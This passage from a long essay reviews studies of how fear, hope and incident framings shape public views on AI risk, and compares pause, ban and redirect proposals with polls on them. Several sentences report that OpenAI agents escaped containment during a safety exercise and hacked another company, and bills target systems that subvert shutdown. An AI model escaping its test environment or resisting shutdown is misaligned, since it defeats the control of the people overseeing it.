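Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that framing AI risk as extinction does badly because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and pay less attention to dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge that they inferred this from research on other subjects. They also found that Google searches for "AI extinction" rose briefly when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023 and otherwise stayed very low. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until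 August 2025, when they rose amid news coverage of the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in a chatbot.

They advise starting with harms that people already recognise and making sure that the resulting laws are broad. A law prompted by a teenager's death could require safety tests before release, independent audits and liability for developers, all of which could also reduce the risk of a catastrophe. They concede that such a campaign might achieve only parental controls. If it worked, it would restrain AI even though most people had not understood the worst danger, which would count against the claim that understanding is necessary for action.

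### Fear and hope

Campaigners who want to talk about catastrophe must also decide whether to offer any hope. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna Roniger describes an experiment with 1,200 Americans that she ran for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. Participants read one of three articles or none. All three explained that AI was advancing rapidly and could cause a catastrophe if people misused it or lost control of it. The fear article dealt only with the risks, the hope article stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

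The fear article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one. Nine percent of those who read the fear article rated the existential risk from AI as extremely high, compared with 2 percent of the control group.

Roniger also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support, but the order was different this time, with the highest average among readers of the hope article. The differences between the three articles were not statistically significant, although an automated summary posted under Roniger's article reports the result as a win for hope. The result shows only that the hope article did about as well as the fear article while causing less alarm, not that hope works better than fear.

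Roniger thinks the hope article did well because readers found it more credible and thought, after reading it, that regulation would be more effective. This bears on Harris's concession that people who see no way out have no reason to accept a devastating truth. Roniger's readers did seem to respond to the idea that a remedy would work. But readers of the hope article also judged the danger to be smaller than readers of the fear article did, so describing remedies did not help them accept the worst of the news.

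Support for a six-month pause was highest among those who read the fear article. People who felt fearful were more likely to support a pause, and people who felt hopeful were less likely to. This makes sense, since a reader who thinks the problem is being solved has less reason to want a pause. A campaign for a pause may therefore need a different tone from a campaign for a regulator, even if both describe the same danger.

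These findings are tentative. Roniger used one article for each emotion, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results. She randomly assigned the articles but not the feelings readers reported afterwards, so the link between fear and support for a pause is a correlation. She calls the work "highly imperfect" and says she tested too many things without robust hypotheses. In a reply to readers, she wrote that Republicans already perceived more risk than others but supported regulating AI less. If so, making them more worried may not be enough to make them support regulation.

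FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises advocates to move away from stories of inevitable harm and to explain how people can design AI to serve the public. Roniger's experiment gives some support for using this language of redirection to win regulation, but suggests that it would be a poor way to win a pause.

### From alarm to policy demands and petitions

In May 2024 researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans for a mock-news experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025. One group read an article of about 400 words on how AI would improve jobs, health care, public safety and education. A second group read an article of similar length on how AI would make the same things worse, and a control group read only a definition of AI. Everyone then answered questions on seven-point scales.

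The negative article lowered people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.80 points and their support for developing it further by 0.67. It raised support for federal regulation by only 0.21. The positive article improved expectations by 0.40 points but did not reduce support for regulation. The articles changed readers' views of AI much more than their views on regulation. Many readers may have already wanted regulation, leaving little room for support to rise.

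These changes in opinion are larger than some earlier ones. In a previous experiment, 58 percent of people who saw no message supported AI development, compared with 55 percent of those who read one sentence about its dangers. A whole article may persuade better than a sentence. The researchers also dropped anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to skim, so this removed the least patient people from only the other two groups, which could have distorted the comparison.

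In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Most read a statement by a fictitious politician about the economic effects of AI and automation. The pessimistic version predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised to protect workers, the optimistic version promised growth and new jobs, and the balanced version combined the two. Participants then chose whether to support one of three matching, real petitions on Change.org.

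| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Gives job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | – | 45% |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | +12.1 points | No significant change |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | +5.5 points | −3.5 points |
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −2.9 points | −3.0 points |

According to the paper's subtitle, politicising AI reduces "mobilization potential". The balanced and optimistic statements did reduce it, but the pessimistic one, which is the closest to a campaigner's warning, did not. The pessimistic statement made people want the government to act but did not make them more ready to act themselves.

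About 43 percent of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3 percent did. The survey's design may explain part of the drop, because the link to the petition came on the last screen, well after the question. But the climate research found a similar gap between what people said they would give and what they gave. Most message tests record only what people say they would do. Roniger found that readers of the fear and hope articles were more likely to say they would look for information or start a conversation about AI risk, but she did not check whether they did.

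The effects also faded. When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the same people again about two months later, the policies people wanted no longer differed according to which statement they had read. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won the American election and the German government had fallen, so participants had a lot of other political news to think about. Campaigners would face the same competition for attention, but they can repeat their message, which the researchers did not do.

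Battiston and colleagues mainly wanted to explain why AI had not divided voters as immigration has. Statements on AI tended to weaken people's existing beliefs. The pessimistic statement had the most effect on optimists, and the optimistic one on pessimists. Of the people who signed a petition, 52 percent chose the balanced one, 36 percent the pessimistic one and 12 percent the optimistic one. They conclude that a party looking for an issue to divide voters would gain little from AI.

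Low polarisation could make restraint easier, since both sides could support the same rules. It could also mean that no party proposes any, although almost two-thirds of people want politicians to intervene. The data come from late 2024, before data centres became an issue in the American midterm elections, so parties may now have a reason to fight over AI.

### Company heads and a real incident

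Harris and other campaigners often cite warnings by the heads of AI companies about their own products. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the American research firm Engagious, suggests that this persuades some audiences but not others. Engagious played scripts about AI risk to separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened.

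In the first round, at the end of July 2026, the script quoted warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, in August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says talk of catastrophic risks no longer seemed like fearmongering.

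An incident may well be more persuasive than a warning from someone who profits from the technology, but these tests can't show that it is. Engagious held new groups for the second round and changed other parts of the script. It replaced the argument that AI makes people "dumber" with one that AI dehumanises them, and it acknowledged that the risks sound like Hollywood. Any of these changes could have helped. The report gives no group sizes or scores and names no client, so readers can't tell how large the effect was or who had an interest in the result.

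In an experiment with 2,142 Americans, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*) found that describing AI's environmental impact as positive or negative shifted support for regulation, while the choice of messenger made very little difference. This gives some reason to doubt that the messenger is so important, though people may care more about the source when the claim is that AI could kill everyone.

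In the first round of focus groups, participants supported six proposed measures, including government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that holds more widely, campaigners can win support for some safeguards without first convincing people of the risk of catastrophe.

The other concerns China. Some conservative men feared that if the United States restrained itself, nothing would make China do the same. Most of them supported a binding international agreement. They were reasoning like players in an assurance game. More evidence of danger would not have settled their doubts, which were about whether China would also restrain itself.

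### Longer exposure to the arguments

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave people much more to read than a headline. Between January and May 2026, Americans each read a packet of three articles, with a comprehension test after every article, and spent 38 minutes on average on the whole task. Hou and colleagues kept only the 815 participants who passed. They used most of the packets to test whether describing AI in human terms, such as "thinking" and "making decisions", affects readers' views. It made little or no difference to what readers believed about losing control of AI, losing jobs to it or who should be responsible for its harms.

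Ninety-seven people read a "Doomsday" packet about catastrophic dangers instead, and their views did shift substantially. They also began to describe chatbots in more human terms. A text's claims about the danger seem to matter much more than whether it says a model "thinks". Hou and colleagues questioned readers right after they finished, so the experiment did not measure whether the shift lasted.

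At a public talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spent about 13 minutes summarising the case made in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote, which argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before Soares took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the talk. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

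Newcomers accounted for much of the change. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers. Kestin and Soares interpret this gain as a sense of greater clarity.

The study shows that a well-argued case can sway interested newcomers on the night, but not that those who felt clearer had a more accurate view. An hour with a skilled speaker could make a newcomer more confident whether or not the speaker was correct, and the talk had little effect on people who already knew the arguments. The study also had no control group, its audience had chosen to attend, and one of its two authors gave the talk.

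### *The Day After*

A film is an even longer exposure. About half of the United States watched *The Day After*, the drama that Harris takes as his model, when ABC showed it on 20 November 1983. Overpeck (2012), a history of the broadcast, describes how it led to weeks of media coverage and drew more people into the debate about nuclear weapons. Some of the film's opponents came close to calling it unpatriotic.

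To measure the effect of the film *The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards (*Fallout From The Day After*, 1989). They asked how much nuclear war was on people's minds and whether people thought their own political actions could help prevent it, which comes close to measuring a sense of agency. Their findings contradicted the impression that reports of opinion polls had given. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the film made nuclear war more salient.

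Another study from the period found that viewers felt more negative about nuclear weapons after the film than before. The study also included 316 students who had not watched the film, and they had become more favourable towards nuclear warfare. The publicity around the film may have made these students think about nuclear war without showing them its horror. Most other studies of the film did not find this pattern, although Schofield and Pavelchak's data gave it some support.

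None of these comparisons is a true experiment, because no one could assign people to watch or miss the broadcast. People who chose to watch may have differed from those who did not, and everyone was exposed to the same weeks of argument in the news. The evidence is consistent with the film having changed how some viewers felt about nuclear weapons, but it does not show a lasting shift in public opinion and does not cover government policy.

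The claim about policy depends almost entirely on Ronald Reagan, who watched the film at Camp David about a month before the public did. In *The Day After*, an article on the film's influence, Craig (2023) argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to "a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy". Reagan wrote in his diary that the film left him "greatly depressed". But in the longer excerpt that Mental Floss quotes, he went on to conclude that the United States had to do all it could "to have a deterrent" and to make sure there was never a nuclear war.

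That conclusion matched the policy he already had. The depressing film may still have made him keener to negotiate later, but other events of those months could have done the same. The Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in September, and a NATO exercise alarmed Soviet commanders in November. Craig himself describes the film as one influence among several. If it did change Reagan's mind, it did so at a private screening, so common knowledge among a hundred million viewers played no part.

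Trippenbach and colleagues think the film had an advantage that films about AI lack. People in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War, so nuclear destruction was not remote to them. No one has lived through an AI catastrophe, but Engagious's results suggest that a real incident could partly make up for this by giving audiences an actual event to think about.

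### *The AI Doc*

The Center for Humane Technology treats *The AI Doc*, the 2026 documentary in which Harris appears, as part of a campaign. Its web page for the film, also titled *The AI Doc*, offers viewers a discussion guide, the Center's AI Roadmap and an invitation to join a group called the Human Movement. When the film reached Netflix in September 2026, the Center wrote in *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) that "hundreds of millions of people" could now see it and called this a huge opportunity to speed up public understanding. That figure is the number of people with access to the film, not the number who have watched it.

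In an October interview, Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), Harris said that the race changes, as he hopes it will, once the fear of everyone losing becomes greater than each side's fear of losing to the other. This claim is about payoffs as well as knowledge, and is more defensible than the claim that clarity is enough.

The film's director, Daniel Roher, was about to become a father when he began work on it. He first interviews people who expect disaster and then, after his wife asks him to find some hope, people who expect great benefits. This combination resembles Roniger's mixed article, which raised perceived risk less than the fear article did. Roher does not seem to have been reassured. He told Democracy Now! that he was "really scared" and struggling to compartmentalise what he had learned.

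Some people who know the subject think the film misinforms. In *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, Muldowney and Bender (2026) call it "a vehicle for hype" and say its high production values disguise a naive view of the technology. Emily Bender, a linguist Roher interviewed for the film, had expected him to make sense of the debate for his audience and thinks he did not. If she is right, the film could frighten and mobilise viewers without giving them clarity.

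No one appears to have published a measurement of the film's effect on viewers. Researchers could measure it without much difficulty by inviting a random half of a large sample to watch the film, then surveying everyone a month later to see who had contacted a politician or joined a campaign. They could also ask participants how many other people they thought shared their view of AI. That question matters most to Harris's argument, and none of the AI message experiments seems to have included it.

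*The AI Doc* may do worse on that last question than its model, *The Day After*. People who watched *The Day After* in November 1983 knew that much of the country was watching at the same time, and they could talk about it at work the next morning. Someone who streams *The AI Doc* alone has little idea who else has seen it.

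## What pause, ban, slow-down and redirect proposals contain

A viewer of *The AI Doc* who wants to act could support proposals ranging from prison sentences for building superintelligence to a tax reform that makes workers cheaper to employ. Campaigners and journalists label these proposals "pause", "ban", "slow-down" or "redirect", but the labels don't reliably describe what the proposals contain. Some pauses have no end date, some bans have conditions for lifting them, and some proposals would stop one kind of AI while encouraging another.

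### Seven proposals compared

The Future of Life Institute organised the March 2023 pause letter and a short October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's co-founder, set out a more detailed plan in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The Center for Humane Technology argues for redirection in its AI Roadmap, as do the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson in *Power and Progress* (2023), a history of technology. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against drastic measures in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

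| Proposal | What it restricts | For how long | Who enforces it | What may continue | Future on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The laboratories, or governments if they refuse | All other AI work | Society enjoys existing AI and adapts to it |
| Superintelligence statement | Developing superintelligence | Until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Nobody named | Other AI | Health and prosperity from AI tools |
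| *Keep the Future Human* | Systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent; very large training runs | No fixed end | Governments, through control of chips and liability law | AI built as a tool | Powerful tools under human control |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence; advanced AI development | Permanently for superintelligence; until a regulator has set rules for the rest | A new federal agency | Systems that pass review, once there are rules | Left to the public |
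| AI Roadmap | Harmful designs and uses | No fixed end | Lawmakers, courts, designers and users | Development in general | AI that raises human ability and serves democracy |
| *Power and Progress* | No class of AI system | – | Governments, through taxes, subsidies and antitrust law | Development at any speed | Prosperity shared through AI that helps workers do more |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | Nothing drastic | – | Existing institutions | Development at any speed | Gradual change, with people in control |

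The proposals differ greatly over enforcement. The pause letter relied on AI laboratories to stop voluntarily. If they refused, its signatories wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium". The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quoted this line three years later in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Aguirre would have governments track specialised AI chips and ban training runs above 10²⁷ operations. He would also make developers strictly liable for harm caused by the most dangerous kind of system.

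*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the official summary of Sanders and Casar's bill, proposes the harshest penalties: up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. A cabinet-level agency would monitor frontier systems and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. The United States would also seek international agreements and use export controls to stop others from building superintelligence.

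The bill's sponsors present it as holding companies to their own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, notes that Meta had said it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their systems became too dangerous to operate safely. Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. More importantly, the Act would have a regulator decide when a system is too dangerous, whereas each company was to decide this for itself.

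The summary defines superintelligence as any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, or that could easily be modified to do so. Matching human performance is closer to the usual meaning of AGI, and read literally, the clause might apply to models that companies already sell. In the press release, the ban instead covers systems that "surpass human intelligence", as well as systems that subvert shutdown commands. Under the summary, the agency would supervise the removal of that ability. A supporter who had read only one of these documents could easily be wrong about what the bill would prohibit.

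Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty about AI and make society more resilient to accidents and misuse. They expect AI's economic and social effects to take decades, as electricity's did, and think the usual concept of superintelligence is incoherent. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, because its main harms would then be familiar ones such as inequality. They cite Acemoglu and Johnson's book on this point.

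Their conclusion depends heavily on that "if". They describe the outcome they consider most typical and give no probabilities, so a reader could agree that their forecast is the most likely, give superintelligence a 10 percent chance and still want to prohibit it. They also see AI as a tool that people can keep control of without technical breakthroughs. This became harder to believe in July 2026, when more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked another company, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

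### One word for several policies

People who agree that AI could destroy the world have still managed to disagree about what a pause is. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, the blogger Scott Alexander's review of a 2023 debate among such people, distinguishes four policies:

- A simple pause stops the training of large models for a fixed period, such as six months.
- A surgical pause begins just before AI becomes dangerous and lasts as long as the leader can afford. If the West were two years ahead of China, it would pause for slightly less than two years.
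- A regulatory pause lasts until governments have set up an agency able to check new models.
- A total stop has no planned end, because its supporters think that a deceptive AI could fool the regulator or escape during testing.

Nobody in the debate defended the simple pause, though many participants had signed the letter asking for one. Alexander lists two main objections. First, chips would keep improving during the six months, so developers could make a sudden jump at the end, with less chance to find and fix problems than if progress had been gradual. Second, if only careful developers paused, they would lose their lead to careless ones. David Manheim, who favoured a regulatory pause, concluded that the terms had misled people and that many opponents were attacking policies its supporters did not have in mind.

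The temporary halt in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is a regulatory pause with no end date, so it could last for years if Congress failed to fund the agency or the agency failed to agree on rules. The October 2025 prohibition would end once scientists and the public were satisfied. The difference between a "pause" and a "ban" in these texts is often whether development resumes by default. People who support a pause generally expect it to resume, while those who support a ban want the developers to justify resuming it.

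A slow-down is harder to specify than a pause or a ban, because somebody has to choose the speed. Dario Amodei's essays on "pacing" made the idea prominent in late 2026, but he had already said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too. In January, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said he would support a pause on similar terms. One would expect such statements from players in an assurance game, but neither man said how slow development should be. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes leaving that decision to a citizens' assembly independent of both the laboratories and national governments.

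Governments could also slow AI by restricting the resources it needs. A bill that Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026 would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law that protects the public from AI. Voters angry about their electricity bills would get much of what they want, but developers could keep training more capable models in their existing data centres.

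### The case against "pause"

Critics of the word "pause" complain that it offers a choice only about speed. A nurse might support a pause because she objects to software that decides how many patients she sees, or because she fears a system that nobody can switch off. A politician who asks her only whether she supports a pause won't learn what to do when it ends.

Camille Carlton, policy director of the Center for Humane Technology, said the AI Roadmap opens with seven principles because "before we steer, we also need to figure out where exactly we're going". The campaign adviser Anat Shenker-Osorio makes a similar point about movements. On the podcast Computer Says Maybe, she recalled a campaign for asylum seekers held in offshore camps, which replaced demands to end the policy with slogans such as "bring them here" and "let them stay". She credits the change with four victories in 2016.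 The example is suggestive, but many other things can decide a campaign, and a refugee arriving is much easier to picture than a well-governed AI industry.

"Pause Giant AI Experiments", the open letter that made the "pause" label famous, also proposed redirecting AI research, which the label doesn't convey. The letter said it was not calling for a pause on AI development in general. It asked developers to use the pause to write shared safety rules and to refocus their research on making existing systems more accurate, transparent and trustworthy. It also described a long "AI summer" in which society could enjoy the technology it already had.

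A halt is also easy to dismiss as impossible. Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, collected common dismissals in an early essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI*. One was that a slow-down would require convincing a massive number of people. Another was that humanity would never build powerful AI and would instead "die when the Earth is eaten by the sun". The second objection equates any slow-down with a stop lasting billions of years, the kind of all-or-nothing thinking that critics expect a question about speed to produce.

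But changing the word would not remove the practical difficulty. Acemoglu and Johnson want the American government to stop taxing labour more heavily than machines and software, subsidise technology that complements workers, break up the largest technology companies and tax digital advertising. They think workers and citizens need to organise before any of this can happen. A sceptic could call that programme impossible too, and it has more parts that can fail.

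### The case against "redirect"

Supporters of a halt worry that talk of redirection lets everyone agree while AI development continues. When the Center for Humane Technology introduced its Roadmap, its podcast producer, Sasha Fegan, said that many of the principles "really just seem like common sense". Pete Furlong, a policy analyst at the Center, said that many of the ideas had broad support across political divides. Such support helps in passing laws, but a chief executive could endorse the principle that AI should raise human ability and still start training a larger model.

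A useful test of such a proposal is whether it would end any current project, and some of the Center's ideas pass. Harris and his co-host Aza Raskin named several possible laws after films in which things go wrong. A "Prevent Her" law, after the film about a man who falls in love with his operating system, would forbid chatbots designed to seem human, which would affect firms that sell artificial companions. A "No Blade Runner" law would deny AI legal rights and hold people or companies responsible for what their agents do.

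The proposed law that most directly addresses loss of control is a "No HAL 9000" law, which would forbid companies to "ship AIs into sensitive infrastructure that we can't verify are controllable". It goes less far than a ban on development, because it would restrict where companies use a system but still let them build it. The OpenAI agents that escaped in July did so during an exercise, so a rule about shipping might not have prevented it.

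Acemoglu and Johnson's policies would cost technology companies a great deal, but a company could lose an antitrust case, pay the advertising tax and still try to build superintelligence. The policies would therefore do almost nothing to reduce the risk of extinction, which is some people's main fear.

Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that many supporters of caution around her worry too much about overregulating AI or choosing slightly the wrong rules. She considers the harm from those mistakes "minuscule" compared with the harm from failing to stop dangerous AI soon, and adds that badly designed rules will very often just slow development by accident. She also doubts that a stop would last extremely long, and compares refusing one for fear that it would to being on fire and refusing to let anyone put out the flames in case you never get warm again.

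However, rules that bound only the most careful companies might shift AI development to less careful ones, which would be worse than slowing it down. Decker (2026) makes this argument against a unilateral stop in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize. He says that trailing companies would catch up and that the leaders need their lead to take precautions. His objection does not apply to a stop that binds everyone, and Grace's argument is much stronger for that kind of stop.

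Others dispute her claim about restarting. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI's present speed depends on heavy investment, that investors scare easily and that a pause would therefore probably bring an "AI winter". The essay holds that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. But wolajacy also expects better chips to keep advancing AI in the long run. If so, a pause would only slow progress, which many of its supporters would happily accept.

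In the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett pointed out that supposedly temporary moratoria on atmospheric nuclear tests and some genetic engineering had become permanent. But the nuclear powers could still test underground, so they had little reason to resume atmospheric tests. If AI were as valuable as its builders believe, governments and companies would have a strong reason to resume developing it.

On Alexander's estimates, whether stopping AI reduces the overall risk depends on how long the stop lasts. He put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20 percent, and the chance that humanity without AI would be dead or in steep decline within a century at at least 50 percent. Suppose, for simplicity, that both outcomes are equally bad and that the risk without AI is a constant 0.7 percent a year, which compounds to about 50 percent over a century. A ten-year pause would then carry a risk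 of about 7 percent, and would be worth it if people used the time to cut the danger from AI from 20 percent to below about 14 percent. A permanent stop would be riskier than going ahead with AI. Alexander expects the other dangers to take generations to become critical, which would make a short pause less risky than calculated here, and he favours short, carefully designed pauses.

Grace also thinks that advocates exaggerate the danger of involving the public, whom some of them seem to picture as "a kind of wild and crazy god". Harris would agree on this, though he talks about steering and she talks about stopping.

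### Stopping one thing and building another

A campaigner can call for both stopping some AI development and redirecting the rest. Aguirre's essay argues for preventing AGI and superintelligence, and describes what to build instead. He would stop developers from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system, and encourage them to build "Tool AI", which has some of these qualities without the dangerous combination. For example, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins can be excellent at that task and pose no risk of taking over. Similarly, under the Montreal Protocol, companies gave up CFCs but kept making refrigerators.

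The plan depends on maintaining a boundary between tools and agents, and customers will pay for systems close to that boundary. An assistant that books a trip is more useful if it can also deal with a cancelled flight by itself. Each improvement adds a little autonomy or generality, and a developer could reasonably say that none of them crosses the boundary.

PauseAI US, a group whose name suggests that it has no interest in destinations, has thought about them in some detail. Elmore and De Simone, two of its leaders, compare a pause to the care that goes into a safe aircraft and insist that "pausing AI is progress". They reject the view that developers should carry on as soon as they know how to make superintelligence obey. Even an obedient one, they argue, might leave people so dependent on its decisions that they became "a domesticated species". Before anyone builds it, they might want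 to see:

- trustworthy national and global institutions to oversee it;
- plans for mass job loss, and for keeping human decisions in law and politics;
- safeguards against control by private companies or by a single country;
- broad consent, for example through a global referendum;
- a culture that thinks more seriously about future generations.

This list answers the criticism that pause advocates don't say what a pause should lead to, but it also suggests that their pause would be very long. No government has ever organised a global referendum, and it is hard to say how anyone would know that a culture had changed enough. People who want six months to write safety rules and people who want everything on the list could campaign together for a pause, then disagree bitterly once the six months were over.

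The Act combines the two approaches less fully. Its regulator would have to decide which systems are safe enough to build, so it would shape the direction of AI as well as its speed. But neither the summary nor the press release describes what AI should be for. Sanders says that the people of America and the world "must determine that future". This omission can be defended as leaving the choice to the public, or on grounds of urgency, since the burning man in Grace's example would not wait for a heating plan before putting out the fire. But it leaves opponents free to portray the future under the Act as stagnation.

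### Stories about who can change the course

The proposals reflect different beliefs about who can act. *The Stories We Govern By*, a 2025 conference paper by Oldenburg and Papyshev, examines one text from each of three groups: people worried about extinction, "accelerationists" who want AI as fast as possible, and critical scholars concerned with present injustice.

| Text | What happens by default | Who can change it |
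|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *The Problem* | Superintelligence disempowers or kills everyone | Governments acting together, with an "off switch" for AI development |
| Marc Andreessen, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* | Free markets and technology bring abundance, unless regulators get in the way | Entrepreneurs and engineers |
| Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), *Research Philosophy* | AI entrenches existing inequality | Affected communities, who may refuse to build it |

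Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three texts are deterministic. Each presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its writers' preferred remedy, and obscures other ways of governing AI. Oldenburg and Papyshev instead recommend watching how systems behave in use and adjusting the rules accordingly.

Their description of MIRI as "fatalistic" seems wrong. A doctor who tells a patient that an infection will kill him without antibiotics is making a grim forecast, but is also telling him that he can live. MIRI's and Harris's forecasts have the same form. A fairer criticism is that MIRI names a single remedy, which leaves little to do for anyone who cannot influence a treaty. DAIR wants to redirect technology to serve marginalised communities and also defends the right not to build harmful systems at all, so calls for refusal do not come only from people afraid of extinction.

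Comparing texts in this way can show which options writers offer, rule out or never mention. It cannot show that readers' own ideas became narrower, because a reader may reject Andreessen's manifesto. Oldenburg and Papyshev say they do not know how such ideas reach policymakers. Their findings also depend on which text they chose for each group. If they had picked Elmore and De Simone's essay instead of MIRI's, the people worried about extinction would have appeared to have views on jobs, democracy and corporate power.

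AlgorithmWatch, which investigates the social effects of automated systems, makes the sharper objection that arguments about long-term risk take the arrival of AGI for granted. According to its paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), policymakers then plan around AGI as a fact, when they should treat it as an outcome they could promote or avoid. They ask how to align a superintelligence that is supposedly on its way instead of asking what kinds of AI people want.

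Pessimistic determinism is a good description of companies that say AGI is coming and that they had better be the ones to build it, but not of people who want to prohibit superintelligence. In a footnote, Loi and colleagues give Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 article demanding a worldwide shutdown of AI development as an example of it, but someone who thought AGI was inevitable would have no reason to demand a shutdown.

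Loi and colleagues also object to false precision. Suppose that extinction would prevent a trillion future lives and that AI has a 1 percent chance of causing it. The expected loss is then 10 billion lives, more than the number of people now alive, so by this reasoning preventing extinction outweighs every present injustice. They reply that the 1 percent, unlike the odds of a coin toss, comes from asking experts for their opinions about something that has never happened. They add that the calculation leaves no room for rights, which are not supposed to give way whenever the expected benefit is large enough. They also argue that such calculations steer funding, and report that the foundation Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment.

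Expert estimates of the risk vary widely, which supports the critics' objection to precise figures but does not rule out the danger. The case for restraint needs neither an exact probability nor the trillion future lives. Someone who cares only about people now living, and believes only that the chance of superintelligence killing them is too high to ignore, could want to stop it from being built. She could also support the rights assessments and investigations of present harms that AlgorithmWatch recommends, since none of them requires building superintelligence.

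## How the list of policy options changes public support

People who want to stop superintelligence often also want stricter rules for existing AI, and a government could do both. Pollsters usually ask them to pick one, and the most popular option can depend on which others are listed. Most American adults think AI is developing too fast, as Labow reported, but these people might prefer a ban, a slower pace or safety standards.

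### Three policies, two at a time

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely American voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. The institute (AIPI), which conducts polls and research on AI policy, described three policies and had voters choose between them in pairs:

- No regulation: developers face no new rules, and only users answer for illegal uses of AI.
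- A ban: building systems more powerful than today's becomes illegal "for the time being", until research proves that they would be safe.
- Mandatory standards: companies must build safety and security measures into their most advanced models, including guardrails that stop AI from helping to make biological weapons or evading human control.

| Choice | All voters | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
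|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | 63–17% | 73–11% | 56–24% | 60–17% |
| Standards or ban | 66–21% | 64–26% | 69–18% | 66–19% |
| Standards or no regulation | 78–8% | 82–7% | 77–9% | 74–8% |

The remaining voters were not sure. Standards won every pairing, which makes them a Condorcet winner in voting theory. If these voters held a series of votes and dropped the loser each time, standards would win whatever the order of the votes. But someone who wanted a different result could get one by leaving standards off the list, in which case the ban would win by 46 points.

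Support for the ban can change with the alternative offered even if no voter changes her mind. If the same people answered all three questions, as the published results suggest, at least 29 percent (63 + 66 − 100) preferred standards to the ban and the ban to no regulation, which is a consistent ranking. In Kahneman and Tversky's disease problem, by contrast, people answered differently about identical outcomes, which no consistent ranking can explain. The AIPI result is strong evidence that the options offered affect support, but not that voters are confused or easily swayed.

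Both results for the ban would be misleading as headlines. "63 percent choose a ban" suggests that most voters want prohibition, but AIPI itself thinks voters were mostly refusing to leave AI unregulated. "Only 21 percent choose a ban" suggests that most voters oppose one, although many people who prefer standards might be content with a ban.

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), which prints the full question wording, lists the choice between standards and no regulation first. If voters saw the questions in that order, they had just read about standards when they had to choose between the ban and no regulation, so they knew about the third option but could not pick it. By contrast, in the debate before the Gulf War, as Entman described it, people barely considered the missing option. AIPI's survey shows how people answer when an option is left off the list, but not whether talk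 of a ban makes them forget that standards exist.

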